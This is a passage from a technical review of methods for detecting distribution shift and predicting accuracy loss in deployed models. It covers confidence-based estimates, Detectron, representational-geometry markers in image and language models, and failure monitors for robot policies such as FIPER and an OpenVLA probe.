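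The figures for 2021, the crucial year, also conflict. In the text, the vector scores pass 0.80 by the end of the year while AUROC falls to 0.65. A summary table gives 2021 averages of 0.30 for the vector scores and 0.960 for AUROC, with so little spread that they are hard to reconcile with the values in the text.

The comparison between the vector and distribution scores may partly reflect their different scales. In a separate experiment, Bruin shuffled the words in sentences and measured how the representations of several language models moved. At a quarter of the maximum disturbance, the vector scores had risen to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the distribution scores had reached only 0.28. A score that rises this steeply will cross a shared threshold of 0.25 sooner, even if it provides no earlier information. A fairer test would set each threshold at the same false-alarm rate and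 include the model's average confidence, which, like the drift scores, needs no labels.

The thesis gives no false-alarm rate for the reviews, but Bruin reports that the vector scores were noisier and often high well before any measurable loss of accuracy. With only one major decline in accuracy, we can't tell whether those high scores were early warnings or false alarms that a decline happened to follow.

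### Turning distance into an estimate of accuracy

A drift alarm would be more useful if it came with an estimate of how much accuracy the model has lost. AutoEval, which Deng and Zheng proposed in 2021, tries to estimate accuracy from the Fréchet distance between a dataset and the training data. The developer makes many altered versions of a labelled dataset, for example by blurring the images, then measures each version's distance from the training data and the model's accuracy on it. The developer fits a regression line to these points and uses it to estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset from its distance.

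Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested this idea against a simpler signal, the fall in the model's average confidence, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). Suppose a classifier has 76% accuracy and 82% average confidence on familiar images, and its average confidence drops to 67% on new ones. Using the new average confidence as the accuracy estimate gives 67%. Subtracting the 15-point fall in confidence from the known accuracy gives 61%, which corrects for the classifier's overconfidence if it is equally overconfident on the new images. Guillory and colleagues' best version also fits a regression line, so a 15-point fall in confidence can correspond to a larger or smaller fall in accuracy.

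They fitted the lines on artificial corruptions of ImageNet and averaged the results over a range of classifiers. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in percentage points of accuracy. The natural shifts include sketches and video frames.

| Estimate | Other artificial corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
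| MMD | below 7.6 | 10 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 |
| Fall in average confidence | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as the fall in confidence did when the new shift resembled those used to fit the line. On natural shifts it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. A line fitted to blur and noise evidently does not carry over to sketches. Sketches may move representations in directions that affect the classifier more or less than blur and noise do, and movement that leaves the last layer's output unchanged can't affect confidence.

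Confidence, too, fails to predict accuracy when a model is confidently wrong. Guillory and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that other researchers had chosen for fooling ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was 87 percentage points lower on these than on ordinary images. The estimate based on the fall in confidence was off by 39 points, and the distance measures did worse.

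Even among artificial corruptions, a classifier's accuracy can differ widely between datasets that are almost equally far from the training data. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested one classifier on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. Two versions had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training data, but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. When they measured distance with MMD instead, they found a similar pair, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

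Xie and colleagues therefore dropped the comparison with the training data. Their Dispersion Score measures how far apart the classes lie within the new data:

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{j} m_j \, \|\bar\mu - \mu_j\|^2}{k - 1}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $m_j$ is the number of inputs the classifier assigned to class $j$, $\mu_j$ is their average representation, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all inputs. Suppose a classifier assigns 50 inputs to each of two classes, with representations at −2 for one class and +2 for the other. Then $S = \ln 400 \approx 6.0$. If a corruption pulls the groups in to −1 and +1, where they are easier to confuse, $S$ falls to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If it instead moves all the inputs ten units in an unrelated direction, $S$ stays at 6.0, although the Fréchet distance rises by 100. The score can therefore stay the same under a large but harmless shift,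 whereas a distance from the training data can't.

The Dispersion Score accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy across corrupted versions of TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Earlier methods that need no extra training accounted for 85%. Accuracy did not track how tightly the inputs clustered within each class, although tight clusters are normally considered a sign of good representations.

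These results come from artificial corruptions, where Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance also did well, so they don't show how well the score would work under natural shifts. The formula also implies that the score would miss the errors when the model places dogs among the cats, as in the test by Li and colleagues, because the groups stay about as far apart as before while every dog gets the wrong label. Doubling the number of inputs adds 0.7 to the score even if nothing has moved, so an operator can compare scores only between windows with the same number of inputs.

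### Tracking the error rate itself

Many shifts do no harm, so some researchers test for harm directly. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) simulated 7,273 shifts on four datasets covering house prices, bike hire, credit and health. For each shift, they chose one feature and removed either most of the training examples on one side of its median or all the examples in one category. They then trained a model on the rest and gradually brought back the kind of example they had removed.

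This procedure should tend to produce harmful shifts, since the model receives inputs that were rare in its training data. Yet when Amoukou and colleagues ran their tests on the true errors, the tests detected a rise in average error in only 1,218 of the 7,273 shifts (17%), and a rise in the share of large errors in 2,971 (41%). Some of the other shifts may have done damage too slight to detect. Still, a drift detector that caught all 7,273 would have raised alarms mostly about shifts with little or no effect.

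If labels arrive promptly, the operator can track the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one moment chosen beforehand, so an operator who checks a new one every day will sooner or later get a misleading one. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every moment, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. Let $E_1, \dots, E_t$ be the errors so far in use and $E^0_1, \dots, E^0_n$ the errors on labelled data from before deployment. The test raises an alarm when

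$$\hat L(E_1, \dots, E_t) > \hat U(E^0_1, \dots, E^0_n) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat L$ is the lower end of the sequence for the average error in use, $\hat U$ is an upper limit on the original error, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the average error never exceeds the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the chances that the two limits fail. The operator can set this total to 5%, for example. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift.

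The average runs from the first day of use, so a long period of good accuracy delays the alarm. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with a 10% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of two points, the running average takes another 2,500 predictions to reach 12%, not counting any allowance for sampling error. After 100,000 predictions at the 10% rate, it would take 25,000. Restarting the test every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

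A test with this guarantee also can't be relied on to forecast harm. Any alarm before the average error passes the limit counts as false, so a test that regularly fired early would break the guarantee. An operator can still get some warning by setting the tolerance below the loss that the service can bear. If a clinic could cope with five extra errors per hundred scans, a test with a tolerance of one extra error would probably fire before the increase reached five, as long as errors grew slowly. But it would also fire if the increase stopped at two, which the clinic could cope with.

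### Estimating errors without labels

Amoukou and colleagues adapt this test for cases where labels arrive late or never. They train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. These predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled data from before deployment, it looks for a cut-off in predicted error above which at most 20% of inputs actually have small errors. After deployment, it tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off.

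Suppose the cut-off flags 10% of the labelled inputs: 8% with large errors and 2% without. In use, the flagged share rises to 25%. Ignoring the margins for sampling error, the test subtracts the same 2 percentage points to estimate that at least 23% of inputs now have large errors, up from 8%.

This inference assumes that the share of wrongly flagged inputs has not grown. If so, the false-alarm guarantee is the same as with labels. A benign shift can violate this assumption if the new inputs look difficult but the model handles them well. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, and argue that a large one would require a shift concentrated on the rare inputs whose error is low but whose predicted error is high.

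On the simulated shifts, their method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Feeding the predicted errors straight into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. (The two methods define harm differently, one by the share of large errors and the other by the average error.)

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on data from the other states between 2014 and 2018. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms came on average 427 people after the shift began. The direct approach detected 1% of the harmful shifts. An operator could therefore take an alarm from their method seriously, but the absence of an alarm would be little reassurance,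 because the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

They note that any number that correlates with error could replace the second model, including the classifier's own confidence. A density score could also be used, but for classifiers, the results on skin lesions, tissue slides and everyday photographs suggest that confidence would usually work better.

### Detectron

Detectron, introduced by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, needs far fewer inputs. It relies on the idea that many functions fit the training data equally well where examples are few. Given the deployed classifier $f$, the method tries to train another classifier $g$ that still fits the training data but disagrees with $f$ on the new inputs. The more the training data constrain the answers on those inputs, the harder it should be to train such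 a $g$.

For each new input, $g$ minimises

$$\tilde\ell = -\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{c \ne f(x)} \log \hat y_c,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that $g$ gives to class $c$. This loss is lowest when $g$ spreads its probability evenly over all the classes that $f$ did not choose. With three classes, it is 2.3 if $g$ gives 80% to $f$'s choice and 10% to each of the others, and 0.7 if $g$ gives 50% to each of the others.

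The training data must take priority, or $g$ could disagree with $f$ everywhere. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore give each of the $n$ new inputs a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. They train up to five classifiers in turn, each trained to disagree with $f$ on the inputs where the earlier ones agree with it, and record the share of new inputs on which at least one disagrees.

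Because the classifiers can disagree even on familiar data, the test repeats the whole procedure 100 times on unused familiar samples of the same size, and raises an alarm if the new inputs produce more disagreement than 95% of those runs. A second version uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

The next table compares how often the entropy version and the relative Mahalanobis distance detected a shift at a 5% false-alarm rate. The shifts were a recreated test set for CIFAR-10, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart-disease records from different countries' health systems.

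| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue slides | Relative Mahalanobis | 16% | 40% | 89% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Heart disease | Relative Mahalanobis | 11% | 36% | 66% |

All three shifts lowered the deployed classifiers' accuracy. On the new CIFAR-10 images, the relative Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm no more often than it would have on familiar data, so an operator relying on it would have missed a harmful shift. But Detectron's advantage over the best alternative was sometimes small. An ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks detected the CIFAR-10 shift 33% of the time with 10 images.

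Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it can't detect a change in the correct answers. It also requires the training data and enough computing power to train several classifiers. If they train too long, they learn to disagree on everything, including familiar inputs. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so an operator who ran it every day on unshifted data should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A confidence sequence instead limits the chance of raising any false alarm at all.

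Disagreement is also weaker evidence of harm than the name of the test suggests. On CIFAR-10, the deployed classifier tended to be wrong on the inputs where the new classifiers disagreed first, so disagreement does carry some information about error. But it shows only that the training data don't settle the answer, and the deployed classifier may still be right. The false-alarm rate comes from familiar data and the three benchmark shifts were all harmful, so these results don't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm on a benign shift.

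Ginsberg and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and their test, Detectron, quickly raised an alarm when given photographs of other people. They warn that if hospitals used Detectron to decide where a model may run, patients at a hospital where it raised an alarm might receive worse care. If the shift there were benign, those patients would lose a model that worked for them.

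## Can a model's geometry before deployment predict how it will cope with shift?

Every monitor described so far needs new inputs. A developer choosing between two trained models would like to know, before running either on shifted data, which is more likely to cope with it. A measurement on familiar data can at best indicate which model is more vulnerable. It can't predict when a failure will come, because its value stays the same until the weights change.

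Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested a range of geometric measurements on image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They found that among classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar images, those that represent each class in fewer dimensions tend to have representations that are less useful for new classes.

### The markers

Each class forms a cloud of points in the penultimate layer. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the cloud fills:

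$$D_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the cloud's $i$-th principal direction. A cloud with variances 4 and 0.25 has a ratio of 1.12, so it is nearly a line. If the two variances were equal, the ratio would be 2. The numerical rank is cruder. It counts the directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance, and is 2 in both cases.

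Another marker measures neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers late in training to pull each class towards a single point:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{P} \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks an inverse that ignores directions in which the means hardly differ. If two classes have means 8 units apart and a variance of 4 along the line between them, the variance of the means is 16. NC1 is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4/16 = 0.125$, and it would be lower if the classes were tighter.

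The markers that Chou and colleagues favour are based instead on how few dimensions are enough to keep the classes apart. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the class clouds in at least half of random projections.

To calculate it, they draw random directions $t$ and find, for each one, the point in each cloud that matters most for separating the classes. They split each of these anchor points into the average anchor point for its class and a deviation from that average. With the averages as the rows of a matrix $S_0$, the deviations as the rows of $S_1$, and $S = S_0 + S_1$, they compute

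$$a = (St)^\top (SS^\top)^\dagger (St), \qquad b = (S_1t)^\top (S_1S_1^\top)^\dagger (S_1t), \qquad c = (S_1t)^\top (S_0S_0^\top + S_1S_1^\top)^\dagger (S_1t).$$

Averaging over many draws gives three markers:

- The **effective dimension**, $D = \mathbb{E}[b]/P$, measures how many directions the deviations spread over.
- The **effective radius**, $R = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[c]/\mathbb{E}[b-c]}$, measures how large the deviations are relative to the class averages.
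- The **utility**, $\Psi = \mathbb{E}[c]/\mathbb{E}[a]$, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

Together they determine the critical number:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \mathbb{E}[a] = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

For two classes with $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, this comes to about 11. Reducing $D$ to 8 lowers it to about 9. A low effective dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, so a developer who looked only at familiar data might take it for a good sign.

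### Training on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained convolutional networks of several designs on CIFAR-10. For each combination of design and training algorithm, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images.

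They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its representations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They measured performance under shift by the probe's test accuracy. This accuracy varied widely between networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Participation ratio, effective dimension and utility all correlated positively with probe accuracy across the network designs, both training algorithms and both sets of new classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor, although keeping only networks with similar accuracy limited how strongly it could correlate with anything. NC1 was less consistent than the three best markers, and numerical rank worked in most settings but failed in a few. The markers predicted probe accuracy about as well when computed on training images as on held-out ones, so a developer would not need to hold out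 data to compute them.

However, the probe's accuracy shows how useful the representations would be for building a new classifier from labelled examples, not how accurate the deployed model is, which has no labels for the new classes.

Chou and colleagues also tested the original classifiers on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, fog or altered brightness. This test is much closer to what an operator faces when a camera ages. Accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one, and the link between compressed classes and poor performance no longer held.

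### Choosing between pretrained models

The second test used 20 networks from the PyTorch software library, each available with two sets of weights. The second set, v2, always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would do better on nine other image collections, again measured with linear probes. They made no prediction if the two markers disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error.

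The table shows three of the networks. The last two columns give probe accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Flowers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0% | 88.3% | 40.4% |
| | v2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 23.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 81.1% | 27.6% |
| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 82.3% | 28.0% |
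| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 99.6% | 46.9% |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 99.6% | 55.2% |

For RegNet, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy were far worse at telling aircraft apart, as the markers predicted. For the vision transformer ViT-H/14, the markers predicted that v1 would do better, but v2 did better on seven of the nine collections.

Overall, the markers picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues give 37% for the usual rule of picking the higher ImageNet accuracy. That figure seems to cover all 20 networks, but the rule did no better on the 126 comparisons where the markers gave a verdict. (The paper counts 15 networks with a verdict, but 126 comparisons correspond to the 14 in its results table.)

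| Rule | Correct comparisons, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always v1 | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 (32%) |

The middle row, calculated from the published accuracies, makes the result less impressive. The markers predicted that v1 would transfer better for 13 of the 14 networks, so they were right mostly because v1 usually does. They beat always choosing v1 by only seven comparisons, all from Wide ResNet. The rule for the markers came from the CIFAR-10 experiments, whereas nobody could have known beforehand to always choose v1. But the 126 comparisons come from only 14 networks, most of which differ between v1 and v2 in similar ways, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

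The markers also got the direction right less often on the three vision transformers (12 of 27 comparisons) than on convolutional networks (80 of 99).

Other markers and pairs of markers, including NC1, numerical rank and the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76%. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers or cars instead of training a probe on frozen networks, v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but both sets of weights ended at about the same accuracy.

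### Overspecialised features or training settings?

Chou and colleagues attribute the pattern to overspecialisation. A network can separate its training classes with a few features, some of them shortcuts, such as grass in the background of pictures of cows. If it discards everything else, its classes become compact, and few features remain that could help with new classes. This would also explain why the markers don't predict performance on corrupted images, where the old features may still be enough if the network can detect them through the noise.

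High dimension alone doesn't make a network generalise well, since untrained networks have it too and generalise badly. The account applies only to networks that have already learned the familiar task about equally well. Chou and colleagues suspect that NC1 and numerical rank did worse because they don't distinguish the variation that matters for classification from the rest. But the participation ratio doesn't either, and it was one of the best predictors.

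These results don't show directly that the low-dimensional networks rely on shortcuts. Training settings might instead change both the geometry and the usefulness of the features, without one causing the other. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks of the same design differed only in their training settings and random seed. The v2 ImageNet weights often come from newer training recipes, some with label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Earlier research found that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse. If label smoothing also harms transfer in some other way, the markers would still predict the harm, but increasing a network's dimension wouldn't fix it.

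Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, give better evidence of causation because they changed the geometry deliberately. They trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes. When they added a penalty for representations that lie too close to their nearest neighbour, neural collapse weakened and probe error fell on eight other image datasets.

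Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics of the whole training batch. Replacing it with a method that treats each image separately had a similar effect. NC1 rose from 1.40 to 2.18, and probe error fell from 52.0% to 41.9%. Error on the familiar classes hardly changed (12.5% against 12.6%). This is a weaker test of whether reduced collapse causes better transfer, because batch statistics may also harm transfer in other ways. Harun and colleagues also combined their changes in a small vision transformer. Its NC1 was 5.8, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary version, but probe error was almost the same (52.6% against 52.7%). So weaker collapse probably helps transfer in some convolutional networks, but it isn't enough to improve transfer in every architecture.

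Their results also suggest that a model whose features adapt well to new classes may be harder to monitor for the arrival of those classes. In the less collapsed part of VGG17, probe error was 41.9%, but an OOD detector missed 87.6% of unfamiliar images. In a later, more collapsed part, probe error was 66.4% and the detector missed 65.1%. The detector used class scores instead of density, but tightly clustered classes should help density scores as well.

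Other kinds of robustness can have the opposite relationship with dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a lower participation ratio for image models that better resist adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool them). However, the paper measures this ratio on the set of images that a model assigns to a class, not on the latent representations of real images.

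### Spread-out representations in language models

For language models, the most direct equivalent is dispersion, the average cosine distance between the representations $E_i$ of $N$ pieces of text:

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left[1 - \frac{E_i \cdot E_j}{\|E_i\|\,\|E_j\|}\right].$$

Dispersion is 0 if all the representations point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that texts a model predicts well have more dispersed representations than texts it predicts badly, across several model families and types of text.

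They also built batches of exam questions with different shares of correct answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dispersion rose from 0.080 when every answer was wrong to 0.140 when every answer was right, while the model's ability to predict the question text hardly changed. After calibration on labelled questions, dispersion estimated accuracy on other questions from the same exam to within about two percentage points. But like the Dispersion Score for image classifiers, dispersion must be measured on the data on which the model may fail, so the estimate is not a prediction made before deployment.

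A second measure, the dispersion gap, needs only the model's output matrix, which converts the last representation into a score for each token. For mathematics, it adds the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and ordinary words. Across 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on mathematics problems. But both rise during training, so the number of training steps might have predicted accuracy just as well.

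Comparisons between finished models are less convincing. Li, Li and colleagues report correlations above 0.95 for variants of the Qwen model. The gap ranks variants of the same size correctly, but their published gaps for eight variants of three sizes give a rank correlation of only about 0.43. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with a gap of 2.59 solves 50% of the problems, while a 14-billion-parameter model with a gap of 2.21 solves 94%.

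To test whether the spread of representations affects performance, they trained small GPT-2 models with an extra penalty and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Squeezing the representations together raised perplexity from 83 to 102 after 1,000 steps, while pushing them apart lowered it only to 82. Extreme compression evidently does harm, but ordinary training on a single kind of text may already provide most of the useful spread.

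Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested the rival explanation directly. They trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of text. Their main marker was effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses:

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right),$$

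where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value's share of the total. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and one dominant value brings it close to 1.

The models were trained on a broad mixture of text, then run on program code to test them under shift. The table gives each marker's rank correlation with the loss on code, where a higher loss is worse.

| Marker | Correlation with loss | After controlling for training settings |
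|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the output matrix | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Effective rank of the representations | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity of the representations (1 minus dispersion) | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The two effective ranks correlate strongly with loss but in opposite directions, and both correlations nearly vanish after controlling for model size and training settings. The settings produced most of the differences between these models, so controlling for them leaves little variation for any marker to explain. It would also hide any effect the settings have on loss through geometry. This hardly matters for prediction, because a developer already knows the settings. Adding a marker to a forecast based on model size, computing budget and amount of training text didn't usefully improve it. Loss on familiar text predicted loss on code better than effective rank did.

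In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, larger batches steadily raised the effective rank of the output matrix, but loss fell only up to a point and then rose again, so a higher rank did not always mean a lower loss. They advise against stopping a training run just because effective rank is falling. Their models were tiny by current standards, and effective rank depended less on batch size in the larger ones.

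In larger models, too, the direction of the relationship depends on the stage of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed models with up to 12 billion parameters. After an early collapse, the effective rank of their representations grew two- to threefold while the models memorised short phrases. It then shrank while they got better at questions that depend on longer passages. Fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences expanded the representations again. The models then performed better on data like the fine-tuning data but became less robust on other data, so a rule that favours higher dimension would have wrongly predicted greater robustness at that stage.

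## Do robot policies show internal signs before a task fails?

A robot attempting a task acts over dozens or hundreds of steps, so a monitor that checks the policy's representations at every step has time to raise an alarm while the robot can still stop or ask for help. Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and these policies often fail gradually, because a small error puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. For both reasons, robots should be a good case for early warning from latent space.

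### FIPER's two signals

Römer and colleagues built FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It learns from a few successful runs (50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one) and checks for unfamiliar observations and for uncertainty in the policy's next actions.

It detects unfamiliar observations by random network distillation:

1. Pass each observation through the policy's own encoder to get a representation $z$.
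2. Build a network $g$ with random weights and never train it.
3. Train another network $f$ to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on representations from successful runs.
4. During a new run, score each observation by the mismatch $\|f(z) - g(z)\|$.

A large mismatch between $f$ and $g$ suggests an unfamiliar representation, because $f$ was trained to match $g$ only on familiar ones. The outputs of $g$ have no meaning of their own. For example, suppose $g(z) = \sin z$ and $z$ is close to 0 in all the successful runs, so $f$ learns the line $f(z) = z$. The mismatch is then 0.0002 at $z = 0.1$ and 1.09 at $z = 2$.

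The second signal comes from the policy's plans. The policy plans 8 or 16 steps ahead, and because it generates plans at random, FIPER can draw many of them (between 30 and 256) for the same observation. It divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and computes, for each planned step,

$$\hat E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that put the hand in cell $c$. The sum over all planned steps is the score.

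Römer and colleagues use entropy because a wide spread of plans does not necessarily mean uncertainty. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the plans put the hand in one of two cells and the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the plans scatter evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the entropy is 4 bits.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step.

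### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past examples in a way that limits false alarms. In its simplest form here, the developer takes the highest score that each of $M$ successful runs reached and sorts these $M$ values. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest, with

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept. With 50 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, $k$ is 46. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It beats the 46th value only if it takes one of the top five places, which happens at most 5 times in 51, or 9.8%. The limit holds for the whole run, however many steps it has, because the calculation uses each run's highest score.

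Ten successful runs are enough for $\delta = 0.1$, where the threshold is the highest value seen. They are too few for $\delta = 0.05$, because $k$ would be 11 and there are only ten values.

The guarantee covers successful runs only under familiar conditions, and it doesn't specify how many failures the monitor will catch. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold, averaging over values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.10. Detection time is the step of the first alarm as a fraction of the task's maximum length, averaged over the failures that FIPER flagged.

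| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes with a false alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant value (guaranteed) | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band around the average successful run (guaranteed) | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate limit at each step (no guarantee) | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's main published results use the last row. A separate limit at each step gives every run many chances to cross one, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even the guaranteed thresholds produced more false alarms than $\delta$ allows, probably because most of the simulated test runs had altered objects or positions. (FIPER also trains $f$ on the runs that set the thresholds, which strictly breaks the guarantee.)

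### FIPER's results

The test covered three simulated tasks and two with real robots. The runs for PushT and PushChair came from Sentinel, an earlier monitor that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes.

| Task | Test runs | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: push two blocks into matching boxes | 400 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stacking: place a block on a target | 800 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
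| PushT: push a T-shaped object into position | 300 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Pretzel: fold a rope (real robot) | 20 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| PushChair: push a chair under a table (real robot) | 20 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The best earlier monitor in the comparison had an average accuracy of 0.69 and a detection time of 0.35. The novelty score alone had a detection time of 0.18, earlier than FIPER's, but its accuracy of 0.67 was lower than FIPER's. Plan entropy alone had an accuracy of 0.74 and a detection time of 0.25.

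Novelty in latent space was a weak sign of failure until Römer and colleagues combined it with the policy's uncertainty. Another monitor, which measures the distance from each representation to the nearest cluster of familiar ones, raised false alarms on about three quarters of successful runs. The policies could evidently handle many inputs that scored as novel.

The detection time of 0.30 is measured from the start of the run. The study doesn't record when failure became unavoidable, so we can't calculate a lead time from these results.

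### A probe inside OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) assigned a time to each failure. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five simulated tasks, without changing its weights. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs on ordinary images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

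An automatic rule dated each failure to the first step at which the robot took the wrong object, dropped the object or made almost no progress for 25 steps. If none of these happened, it used the time limit. Mahato and Ren then fitted a linear probe to activations from the occluded runs to detect the last steps before a failure. They compared the probe with two simpler signals. The first, the mean direction, runs from the average activation of successful runs to that of failed runs. The second, action disagreement, measures how much the robot's actions vary when the image shifts slightly.

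The table gives the AUROC for separating the 15 steps before a failure from other steps of failed runs.

| Signal | Occlusion | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Mean direction, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – |

The probe reached 0.952 at layer 8 and 0.801 at layer 10. These were the only other layers the study tested out of 32, so an untested layer could be the best one.

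The AUROC of 0.972 is high, but it was measured on runs that were not independent of those used for fitting. The simulator can restart from a stored state, and both sets of runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. A frozen policy that starts from the same state and sees the same black rectangle may repeat almost the same run. The probe could then score well by memorising which arm positions in which layouts came shortly before a failure. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as separating steps in hindsight and don't claim that it predicts failures in independent runs.

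The camera-jitter test, which shifts the image sideways or up and down, partly checks for memorisation. The probe had never seen jittered images, and its AUROC fell to 0.689. That is still better than guessing, so it had learned something beyond the look of a black rectangle. But it had lost most of its lead over the mean direction, and because the jittered runs also began from the shared starting states, 0.689 may itself be too high. A third alteration, to the colours, could not test the probe because all 100 runs succeeded. (This is odd, given that 43 runs failed on unaltered images.)

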